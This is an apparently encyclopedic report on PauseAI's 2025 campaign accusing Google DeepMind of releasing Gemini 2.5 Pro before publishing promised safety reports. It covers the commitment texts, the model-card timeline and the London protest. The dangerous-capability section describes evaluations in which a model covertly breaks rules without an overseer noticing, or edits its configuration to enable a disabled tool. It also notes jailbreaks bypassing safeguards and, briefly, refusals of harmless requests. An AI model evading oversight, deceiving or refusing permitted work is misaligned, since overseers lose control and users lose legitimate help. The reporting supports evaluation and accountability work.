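# PauseAI's 2025 campaign accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul safety commitments

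## What Google promised before 2025, and what PauseAI wanted

In 2025 the campaign group PauseAI accused Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI division, of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These are voluntary pledges that Google and 15 other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The accusation concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google DeepMind model that Google released to the public on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025, and on 29 August it published a letter signed by about 60 UK politicians.

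The Seoul commitments were the latest of several AI safety statements that Google had put its name to since 2023. None was legally binding. They overlap a good deal, and both politicians and campaigners have sometimes described them as firmer than they are, so the wording matters.

### The summit and the signatories

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It followed the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired an online session for world leaders on the first day, and ministers met on the second. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders from ten countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on international cooperation. The companies' pledges are in a separate document.

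The two hosts announced those pledges on the opening day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 companies, including most of the large American developers, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Google is listed as "Google / Google DeepMind". Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, said the commitments would help "establish important best practices on frontier AI safety among leading developers". More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

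No one was responsible for enforcing the Seoul commitments, which included no penalties, inspectors or complaints procedure. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledges in the UK government's announcement but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. The British technology ministry gave no date for mandatory rules. Its spokesperson said the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

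By early 2025, legislation looked further off. A source in the governing Labour Party told the Guardian that Britain's planned AI bill was "properly in the background", according to Computing's *IT Essentials*. The Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era executive order on AI (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A company that broke the Seoul commitments risked little beyond bad publicity.

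### What the Seoul text commits a company to

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, a short document with a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. The commitments cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

Paragraphs I to V cover risk management. The companies agree to assess their models, to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Paragraph VI covers internal accountability, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders. Each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework, a general policy for handling severe risks, before the next summit, in France in February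 2025. Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

PauseAI's complaint rests mainly on paragraphs I and VIII. Paragraph VII and one sentence of the preamble bear on it too.

Under paragraph I, companies "will" assess the risks of a frontier model across its life, "including before deploying that model or system", meaning before making it available for use. The wording on external evaluation, which is testing by people outside the company, is weaker. Risk assessments "should", rather than "will", "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The examples of outside evaluators are independent third parties, home governments and other bodies that those governments approve. The company alone decides what is appropriate. A developer that commissioned no outside tests, but could give some reason for thinking them unnecessary, would have a fair argument that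 it had kept to paragraph I.

In paragraph VII, the companies promise "public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)". They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly pointed out this limit at the time. The commercial exception isn't a general exemption for trade secrets, because a company has to weigh the secret against the public's interest in knowing. The companies should still share the fuller details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

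The commitments define "home government" as the government of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, as Nolan and Kahn observed. This is awkward for a campaign in Britain, because it gives British testers no special claim to see a Gemini model, although they could still count as trusted actors or as an external evaluator. The list of signatories names Google but not Google DeepMind. One could still try to argue that the UK is a home government too, since Google DeepMind is based in London and the British press release named it next to its parent.

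Paragraph VIII supports PauseAI's complaint most directly. In it the companies undertake to explain "how, if at all," outside actors such as governments, academics and the public help assess the risks of their models, judge whether the safety framework is adequate, and check that the company follows it. The words "if at all" allow a company to involve nobody, but it still undertakes to say whether it did. The exception for commercial secrets doesn't obviously excuse silence, because it belongs to paragraph VII and covers transparency about paragraphs I to VI. Paragraph VIII leaves unclear whether the company owes an explanation for every model or only a general account of its practice.

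In the preamble, the signatories also "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices", including public reporting of a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and "internal and external red-teaming". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The preamble does not qualify external testing with "as appropriate", as paragraph I does, so it is stricter on this point.

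The only deadline in the document is for the safety framework, not for reports on individual models. A company has to assess a model before deploying it, but the signatories never agreed when the public should see the results. They also didn't define "deploy", which became a problem when Google described the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental".

### The White House commitments and model cards

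Critics of the Gemini release also pointed to older promises, and on the subject of reports the oldest is the most specific. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

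- the safety evaluations the company carried out, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to disclose them;
- significant limitations in performance that affect how people should use the model;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing of its fitness for deployment.

The companies also agreed to internal and external red-teaming, "drawing on independent domain experts", for all major public releases in scope.

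The commitments explicitly target frontier models, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. They apply only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's own PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. It is a little unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each new release. This hardly matters for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and Nolan and Kahn judged that it was almost certainly in scope. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. These commitments also had no enforcement, and PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted that they did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

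The best practices in the Seoul preamble repeat these eight White House commitments in the same order and nearly the same words. A critic can therefore argue that when Google affirmed public reporting at Seoul, it affirmed the practice it had agreed to in Washington, which was to publish a report for each significant release. Google could reply that the Seoul signatories adopted only the headings, without the explanations beneath them. The first reading seems more natural, because the British government said at the time that the Seoul commitments built on the American ones. Even on that reading, the commitment has no deadline, since a report "for" a release need not come out on the same day.

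Such a report is usually a model card, in which a developer describes a model, its limits and its safety tests. Some companies call it a "system card". BABL AI's *Google Strengthens AI Governance With New Safety Measures* dates the format to 2019. There is no binding standard for what a model card must contain, and its length can range from a couple of pages to a couple of hundred.

### The Hiroshima code

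The G7 governments issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023. AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) lists eleven actions. Under the first, developers should use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" at several points, "in particular before deployment". Under the third, they should publish transparency reports with meaningful information "for all new significant releases", including details of safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming.

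On paper, the code goes further than the Seoul commitments because it recommends external testing before deployment. But it is guidance from governments, which "call on" organisations to follow it in a manner "commensurate to the risks", and nearly every verb in it follows "should".

It is also a little unclear when Google committed to the code. Nolan and Kahn counted Google among the companies that committed to comply after the G7 meeting in October 2023, but PauseAI has written that Google signed in 2025. The later date probably comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that set up a system for companies to report on how they apply the code. In its announcement of the system's launch, the OECD (2025) named Google among 13 developers that had already pledged to complete the first round of reporting. According to CAIDP's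 *Hiroshima AI Process*, 17 organisations published reports in April 2025.

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted a few weeks after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, shows how the company understood its obligations. Google wrote that model cards provide "essential information on models, including known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance". In response to a question on the OECD's form about how its reports reflect significant new releases, Google described its annual Responsible AI Progress Reports and added that model cards and technical reports come out "regularly". It did not commit to publishing anything at the moment of release.

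Google wrote that independent groups evaluate its frontier models "where appropriate". It gave the example of Gemini 1.5, an earlier model, for which external groups had designed their own tests. These groups included "a government body" that Google did not name.

### Bletchley and the British testers

Google's promises about government testing go back to June 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give UK researchers early access to new models, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. Sunak closed the Bletchley summit that November by announcing what he called "a historic agreement" for governments and companies to work together to test models "before and after they are released", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Until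 then, he said, the companies had been judging the safety of their own models.

The agreed text is weaker. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a statement by the chair of the session that lists both Google and Google DeepMind as participants. The participants recognised "the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. They acknowledged that models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring external evaluations of frontier models "developed within their countries". That phrase gives Britain a stronger claim to a role in evaluating Google DeepMind's models than the Seoul definition of a home government does, because the company does much of its work in London. But no company undertook to hand over any particular model.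 The participants closed with a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice.

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the same summit to do this testing. The institute, called UK AISI in this report, changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It examines advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In April 2024, it tested publicly available language models on cyber attacks, chemical and biological knowledge, the strength of their safeguards, and their ability to act autonomously. It found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to bypass a model's restrictions, got past the safeguards.

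UK AISI needed developers' cooperation to test models before their public release, and it soon had difficulty getting access. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute their models before release. Google DeepMind was the exception, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. UK AISI gave a more positive account, describing "real engagement from the leading companies" and saying it had tested one frontier model before deployment.

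A committee of MPs took the refusals as a breach. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access "in contravention of the agreement" at Bletchley. The MPs were relying more on Sunak's account than on the chair's statement, and the statement supports a charge of bad faith better than a charge of breaking a specific promise. The episode also matters for judging Google DeepMind's later conduct, because in the spring of 2024 critics held it up as the company that was keeping its word.

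### PauseAI's aims and its reasons for the campaign

PauseAI formed in 2023 as an international group to call for a pause in frontier AI development, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* gives its ultimate goal as a moratorium "until we can ensure advanced systems will be safe". The group wants the moratorium to be worldwide and internationally supervised. In a press release about a later march, PauseAI (2026) described a public call by the heads of AI companies for a pause as a first step towards binding international regulation.

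The British chapter, PauseAI UK, began with a protest by two men, Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller, about two years before the demonstration at Google DeepMind, according to the Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. Miller later became the chapter's director. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) recalled that when he began to spend most of his time on the chapter, around mid-2025, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, no prominent politician or scientist was associated with PauseAI, and he ran the UK group largely by himself.

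PauseAI wanted to stop frontier AI, but in this campaign it asked Google to publish the documents it had promised on time. Google could have kept all its promises and still built more powerful models at the same speed. PauseAI also conceded that existing models "aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction".

PauseAI's main argument was about precedent. It said that as AI improves, competition between companies will intensify and the stakes will rise. If companies can ignore their commitments while the risks are low, it asked, "what hope do we have of holding them accountable" once AI systems could threaten human existence? PauseAI offered no historical cases to support this prediction about how norms form, but it is plausible, at least in the modest form that a company facing no consequences for a small breach has less reason to avoid a large one.

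PauseAI also had a political reason. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, it acknowledged that the Seoul commitments were voluntary and "not enforced in any jurisdiction", but said Google should answer for breaking them in order to maintain the legitimacy of the AI summits and "facilitate the passage of future AI regulation". On this view, the campaign could be useful whether Google complied, which would make more information public, or refused, which would be evidence that voluntary pledges don't work. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who was not part of the campaign, had already made a similar point about voluntary pledges in April 2025, when he told Nolan and Kahn that if developers kept falling short, lawmakers would have to set enforceable transparency requirements.

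Miller has acknowledged a third motive. He wrote that PauseAI sometimes backs measures short of a pause, partly because they improve safety directly and partly because they "can be instrumental in increasing PauseAI's influence or credibility". His example was the letter to Google DeepMind. An MP can sign a letter accusing a famous company of breaking its word without endorsing a global moratorium.

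The protest's slogan was "Stick to your commitments", but PauseAI's three demands went beyond what Google had agreed to in Seoul. The group wanted Google DeepMind to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models, and to state for each release which government agencies and independent testers took part and when. The Seoul text doesn't define deployment this way, set a timeline for reports, or clearly require companies to name the testers for each model.

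PauseAI at first overstated those commitments. In an early version of its protest invitation, it wrote that Google had pledged testing "with independent third-party evaluators before release", which goes well beyond paragraph I. It later reworded the passage to say that Google had promised only to consider outside results "as appropriate". PauseAI also changed its request, from "proper external testing" before release to timely and transparent reports on the testing that Google does before deployment. It had first written that Google appeared to have violated the White House and Hiroshima pledges outright, but in the final version it described the violation as "at least in spirit".

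## March to June 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety documents

Google published its safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro in instalments over the twelve weeks after the model's release. The first document, on 16 April, had no results from tests for dangerous capabilities. Google added those on 28 April, and in June it described for the first time what outside testers had done.

| Date in 2025 | What Google released or published | Days since 25 March |
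|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, with no safety document | 0 |
| 16 April | First model card: no dangerous-capability results, no mention of outside testers | 22 |
| 28 April | Updated card: dangerous-capability results, and a mention of unnamed outside testers | 34 |
| 6 May | A new preview version of the model | 42 |
| 9 May | Second update of the card, covering the new version | 45 |
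| 17 June | Technical report, with an account of external testing | 84 |

### The release and the "experimental" label

Google launched the model on 25 March as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. It was first available through AI Studio, Google's website for developers, and Gemini Advanced, its paid chatbot subscription. Google then extended it to free users, though PauseAI says anyone could use it for free from the first day. Either way, the public had the model well before the first safety document. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the model's architecture, size, training methods and training data as undisclosed.

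On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn of Fortune magazine that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including development evaluations and assurance evaluations, and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A company runs development evaluations during training to follow a model's progress. At Google, staff outside the team that built the model run assurance evaluations, which inform the decision to release it. The spokesperson didn't mention the dangerous-capability tests that Google DeepMind runs under its Frontier Safety Framework, but the two examples may not have been a complete list.

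A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the news site TechCrunch a different reason. According to PauseAI's timeline, Doshi said there was no model card because Google considered the model an "experimental" release.

Nolan and Kahn also asked whether UK AISI or the US AI Safety Institute had evaluated the model. The spokesperson didn't answer, although Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to test. The reporters considered this silence itself a potential violation, because Google had promised at Seoul to explain what part outsiders play in its risk assessments. Google still hadn't published a model card when their article appeared on 9 April.

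The "experimental" explanation has some merit. A developer that releases an unfinished model to collect feedback expects to change it, and a full report on every version would soon be out of date. But the label does little to reduce the risk. What someone can do with a model depends on its abilities and safeguards, and Google was promoting this one as better than its competitors' models.

The label also had little to do with the model itself, because the "preview" that Google documented in mid-April was the "experimental" model it had released without a report in March. The benchmark scores in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, come from gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, the experimental version of 25 March. In a footnote to the edition updated on 9 May, Google explained that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" would now be called "Gemini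 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)".

Google publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage, so a model that stays experimental might never get a full report (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes Gemini 2.0 Pro, the predecessor of 2.5 Pro, as "released as an experimental model only".

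### The card of 16 April

The first card has a cover and seven numbered pages. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, called it a six-page document, which is reasonable because the seventh page holds little more than a short list of safety measures. Most of the card covers training data, hardware and benchmark performance, and about two pages cover safety.

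In those pages Google listed the types of test it had used: automated and human evaluations during and after training, red-teaming by specialists, automated red-teaming, assurance evaluations, and evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework. Google wrote that its evaluations and red-teaming "were held prior to release". Its internal Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed the findings and decided to release the model.

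The card's only safety figures come from automated tests of content safety, and they are changes relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For text conversations the figure is −3.6%. Google described these as absolute percentage changes, so presumably the share of answers breaking its content rules, which cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and the like, fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google gave neither model's actual rate, so the fall could be a large improvement, such as from 4% to 0.4%, or a small one, such as from 40% to 36.4%.

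The other figures were −2.1% for conversations in several languages, −4.2% for questions about images, +5.7% for the tone of refusals and +12.6% for following instructions safely. After revising its tests, Google recalculated the scores in the May card for the same March model against the same older model, and some changed a great deal. The text figure changed from −3.6% to −7.0%, the image figure from −4.2% to −0.8%, and the figure for following instructions from +12.6% to +4.3%.

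According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the final model in June was slightly worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro on images, with violations up 1.8%. Google added that staff had checked the flagged answers by hand and found that nearly all were either false alarms or not egregious. It also warned readers not to compare scores across documents. That is sensible advice, but it means the April figures are weak evidence of anything beyond a rough improvement on an older model.

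The card has no results for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyber attack. Google wrote that it would publish separate reports on these at regular intervals, "including one coming soon", and a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. The card also has no mention of testers outside the company. The two main problems Google listed under "known safety limitations" were that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and that its refusals could sound "preachy". Twelve days later, Google disclosed that the model had reached a warning threshold for helping with cyber attacks.

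### What the critics said in April

Some of the criticism came before the card was published. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards, but that developers of generative AI did just that. She thought the pressure to be first was lowering safety standards across the industry. The comparison only partly fits Google, which said it had tested the model before release. Nobody outside the company could show otherwise, but Google had plainly delayed telling the public the results. Unlike car makers, who need approval before they can sell a new model, AI developers had no regulator who would have seen Google's results in the meantime.

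Kevin Bankston, the Center for Democracy and Technology adviser who had called for enforceable transparency rules, argued in the same article that companies were releasing models too quickly if they could not keep "even their most basic" promises on safety and transparency.

In a series of posts that Kahn and Nolan reported on 17 April, Bankston called the card "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Bankston offered two explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by the time of the posts. Or it might have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all users.

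Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". In the statement Kahn and Nolan reported, it promised a more detailed technical report when the final version came out and said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston also worried that, under that policy, Google might stop publishing separate results for versions trained further for a special purpose, such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

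TechCrunch also collected the views of outside experts, which Gülen summarised on 18 April. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that because the report contained so little and came out weeks after the launch, it was impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google had last published results from dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February, and doubted its commitment to timely reports. Google had announced a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the week before but had not published a report on it. A spokesperson said one was "coming soon".

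According to Gülen, the experts also complained that the report didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework. The card dated 16 April does mention it, in its list of tests. But readers could learn from the card only that the tests existed, so Wildeford's broader point about verification still holds.

### The dangerous-capability results

Google added its dangerous-capability results to the model card on 28 April and corrected them in the 9 May edition. The results cover the four areas of the Frontier Safety Framework: cybersecurity, machine-learning research, deceptive alignment (a model's ability to undermine human control covertly), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each area, the framework defines one or more critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached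 none of these levels.

The cybersecurity tests are the most detailed. They are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated computer system and retrieve hidden information. Google counted an exercise as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of several attempts. The easy exercises are at the level of a college student, the medium ones a graduate student, and the hard ones an experienced professional.

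Google used two sets of cyber tests. In the older one, called the autonomous offence suite, the model works alone. A poor result is evidence that the model hasn't reached the critical level Cyber Autonomy 1, which is roughly the ability to automate a whole attack on a weakly defended organisation. The newer set tests four skills that attackers need: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. Google uses it to judge whether a model has reached a different critical level, Cyber Uplift 1. A model reaches that level if its help can cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools available in 2024.

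| Exercises solved | March version | 6 May preview | June report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous offence, easy | 75 of 76 | not reported | 74 of 76 |
| Autonomous offence, medium | 10 of 13 | not reported | 11 of 13 |
| Autonomous offence, hard | 1 of 13 | not reported | 1 of 13 |
| Attack skills, easy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Attack skills, medium | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Attack skills, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

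The autonomous offence suite had become nearly useless for tracking progress. Google acknowledged in June that the easy and medium exercises were now too easy and the hard ones still too hard, so scores barely changed between generations. The attack-skills exercises are more informative. The March version solved 21 of the 48, and the version in the June report solved 27, including half of the hard ones. Some of that gain could come from a difference in the number of attempts allowed, which the May card doesn't give.

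For machine-learning research, Google used RE-Bench, a public set of seven programming and research problems that take a skilled person several hours each. It left out two of them because they need internet access. The score depends on two solutions that come with each problem, a valid but poor one that the model starts from and a good one written by a person:

score = (model's result − starting result) ÷ (good human result − starting result)

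A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and a score of 1 means the model did as well as the person. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73.

This figure is a correction. Google explained in the May card that it had recalculated the RE-Bench results using the method of METR, the research organisation behind the benchmark. The text beneath the results still puts the model's average at "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance", which seems inconsistent with 0.73. METR's method takes the best of many attempts, whereas the 10–30% may describe a typical single attempt. Alternatively, Google may have failed to update the sentence. The difference matters because Google cited the model's "poor median performance" in ruling out the critical level for speeding up AI research. In June Google reported that the model's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written ones,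 and that the model had beaten the best human solution in two cases.

The model solved 2 of 5 "stealth" challenges and 2 of 11 situational-awareness challenges in the tests for deceptive alignment. In one stealth challenge, the model handles customer-support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking the company's rules, but it succeeds only if an overseer doesn't notice. The situational-awareness challenges test whether a model can work out how its environment is set up and change it, for instance by editing a configuration file to give itself a disabled tool. Google concluded that the model mostly failed to understand its situation and couldn't yet seriously undermine human control.

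For weapons, Google combined multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones that specialists graded. The specialists found some answers precise and potentially usable, but judged that the model couldn't consistently get a poorly equipped attacker past the hardest steps. Google published no score for this qualitative judgement, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. Google's own staff didn't run open-ended tests on chemical weapons. According to the card, "third party external testers" covered chemistry, but the card doesn't name them or give their results.

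### Alert thresholds and the continuity assumption

On 28 April Google also explained how it could be confident about a new model before it had the model's full test results. It sets alert thresholds for test results "significantly below" the critical capability levels, and tests its models at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. On this basis, Google wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

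Suppose ability in some area can be measured on a single scale, with the alert threshold at A and the critical level at C. Let g be the most that ability can grow between rounds of tests. If the old model scored below A, the new one must score below A + g, so it must be below C as long as g is no larger than C − A.

So the argument holds only if progress is gradual enough to stay within the gap. Google calls this an "approximate continuity assumption". The tests must also show the old model's full abilities, since a model that is stronger than its score may already be above the threshold. They must measure the right thing too, and Google described its attack-skills exercises only as "a proxy" for the help a model could give real attackers.

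Outsiders couldn't check any of this when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the argument relied on Gemini 2.0 results that were not public. As Woodside had noted, Google's latest published results were for a model from February 2024. Google included some of the Gemini 2.0 results in the revised card for comparison, but it did not publish the alert thresholds, so readers can't tell how wide the gaps are.

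The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1. Google thought revisions "in the next few months" could reach the critical level itself. It was putting in place a response plan, with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

This result can be read in Google's favour. An alert threshold is meant to be reached before a model becomes dangerous, and Google judged that this model was still below the critical level, so the threshold worked as intended and the assumption about gradual progress held. But the step from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 used up at least part of the safety margin, and nobody outside Google knows how much was left.

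The alert also meant that Google could no longer use the same argument for the next version. Google recognised this and repeated some of the cybersecurity tests on the preview it released on 6 May. For the other three areas, it relied on the March results without retesting. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, announced the preview as a coding update and wrote that the company had released it "a couple of weeks early" because developers liked the model so much (Kilpatrick, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*). The preview's results appeared in the card three days after its release.

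By June Google was stating the assumption more cautiously. In the May card, Google wrote that if a model stays below the threshold, "we can assume" that later models "will not reach" the critical level before the next tests. In the technical report, it wrote only that they "are unlikely to". Google also disclosed that the alert threshold for automating AI research was higher than human performance on RE-Bench, so a model could match skilled people on every problem without setting off the alert. Google's reason was that AI systems find these problems especially easy because they are short and self-contained. That is a fair point, but most readers would not expect an early warning threshold to be above human level.

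It is unclear when Google ran the dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its policy called for tests after an exceptional jump in ability, and in June it wrote that it had run the full set because the model showed "marked improvements across the board". If Google ran them before it released the model on 25 March, it knew about the cyber alert at release and waited 34 days to tell the public. If it ran them later, people were using the model before Google knew the model had reached the threshold.

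The documents are mixed evidence on whether Google finished the framework's tests before release. In April Google wrote that its evaluations had taken place "prior to release", and its list of them included the framework's tests. In the May card it dropped that phrase from the corresponding sentence and moved the framework's tests to a separate section. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April had not mentioned those tests. Most importantly, Google would hardly have needed to argue from Gemini 2.0 if it had complete results for 2.5 Pro on the day of release. This makes Bankston's first suspicion, that the tests were unfinished, somewhat more likely than the second, but Google gave no dates and the wording of a model card is weak evidence.

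Google handled 2.5 Pro Deep Think, a stronger version of the model, differently and did not treat earlier results as enough for a wide release. According to SecurityBrief US, Google said it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and would give the model to trusted testers before making it widely available.

### What the June report says about outside testers

Google had said the technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. The final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in June, and the report, dated 17 June, has about twenty pages on safety. Google again found that the model had reached no critical capability level and reported the cyber alert.

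The report has the first real account of external testing. Google wrote that a small set of independent groups, including civil society and commercial organisations, had tested the model and been paid for their time. The groups devised their own methods and wrote their own reports. They had "black-box" access, so they could send the model prompts and read its answers but couldn't examine its inner workings. They could also turn off the safety filters, as any user of AI Studio could.

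One group tested whether the model would deceive or sabotage when its goal required it. The group found the model about as capable of scheming as other models, and not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Another group had specialists in biology, chemistry and logistics play attackers who used the model to help plan a set mission. Graders judged whether the plans would work, and found the model's instructions too general to help an attacker. The group testing nuclear and radiological risks concluded that the answers were accurate but not detailed enough to act on. Cybersecurity testers found a marked improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro, consistent with Google's own alert. Other testers examined whether the model could radicalise people or harm democracy, risks for which Google had no equivalent tests.

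These are Google's summaries, since it published none of the groups' reports. Google's staff also decided how severe each finding was. The account still covers a wide range of subjects and is far more informative than the single phrase in the earlier card.

It doesn't show that anyone outside Google tested the model before its public release. The groups spent "a number of weeks" testing the 6 May preview, not the final version released in June. Google wrote that the testing programme had covered "early versions" of 2.5 Pro, which might include the March version, but the only one it named was the May preview, released six weeks after the launch. The 28 April update mentioned external testers eight days before that preview came out. The testers may have had early access to it, or Google may have been describing its usual practice.

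PauseAI wrote that Google had not named the external testers in any of its documents or stated whether governments had been involved. PauseAI was right about the names, but the report is ambiguous about governments. In the general description of its process, Google wrote that for models with new capabilities or significantly better performance it engages outside groups, "including domain experts and a government body". Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly fits that description. But Google didn't identify the body or state that it had tested this model, and the detailed account of who tested it doesn't mention a government. Google didn't disclose UK AISI's part until August.

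## 30 June 2025: the protest outside Google DeepMind in London

PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's office on Monday 30 June, 13 days after Google published its technical report on Gemini 2.5. Because the report was substantial, PauseAI could by then object only that it was late and left gaps about who had tested the model.

PauseAI chose the date more for its own schedule than for Google's. It was bringing volunteers to London that weekend for a conference and planned the protest as the closing event.

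### PauseCon

PauseAI held its first conference, PauseCon, in Shoreditch, east London, on 28 and 29 June. PauseAI UK's invitation, *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), described it as a training event for volunteers, "ending with our largest protest to date". It offered sessions on community building, social media strategy and digital organising. The listed speakers included Joep Meindertsma, founder of PauseAI; Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture; the YouTuber Robert Miles; and David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal.

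The organisers were open about using the conference to build a crowd. They wrote that having so many members in one place was an opportunity to hand out flyers, recruit for the London chapter and attract attention from the public, the media and politicians. They offered accommodation for up to 50 people and told attendees not to lobby or protest inside the venue on the two conference days. PauseAI UK has continued to use conferences to build crowds for protests because it finds that people sign up more readily for a conference than for a protest.

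The event page lists 96 people as having gone to PauseCon, but that is probably the number who registered. PauseAI put attendance at "over 50" in its September newsletter, and the organisers later estimated around 60.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME in August that the group was also worried about apparent violations by other companies and had focused on Google because it was nearby. That is a sensible reason for a small group with a London chapter, but it means the group's choice of Google is not evidence that the company's record was the worst.

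### The mock trial

PauseAI asked its supporters to gather at about half past five in King's Cross, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. They staged a mock trial, with a judge and jury, outside the company's offices in Handyside Street. The format suited the complaint, which no real court or regulator could hear because the Seoul commitments were voluntary.

Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, told the Islington Tribune that Google needed "a big reminder" that the public was watching, even if politicians were not acting. Miller said politicians could no longer plead ignorance, because experts had warned them. He also said he understood why they didn't want to be "doomy and gloomy".

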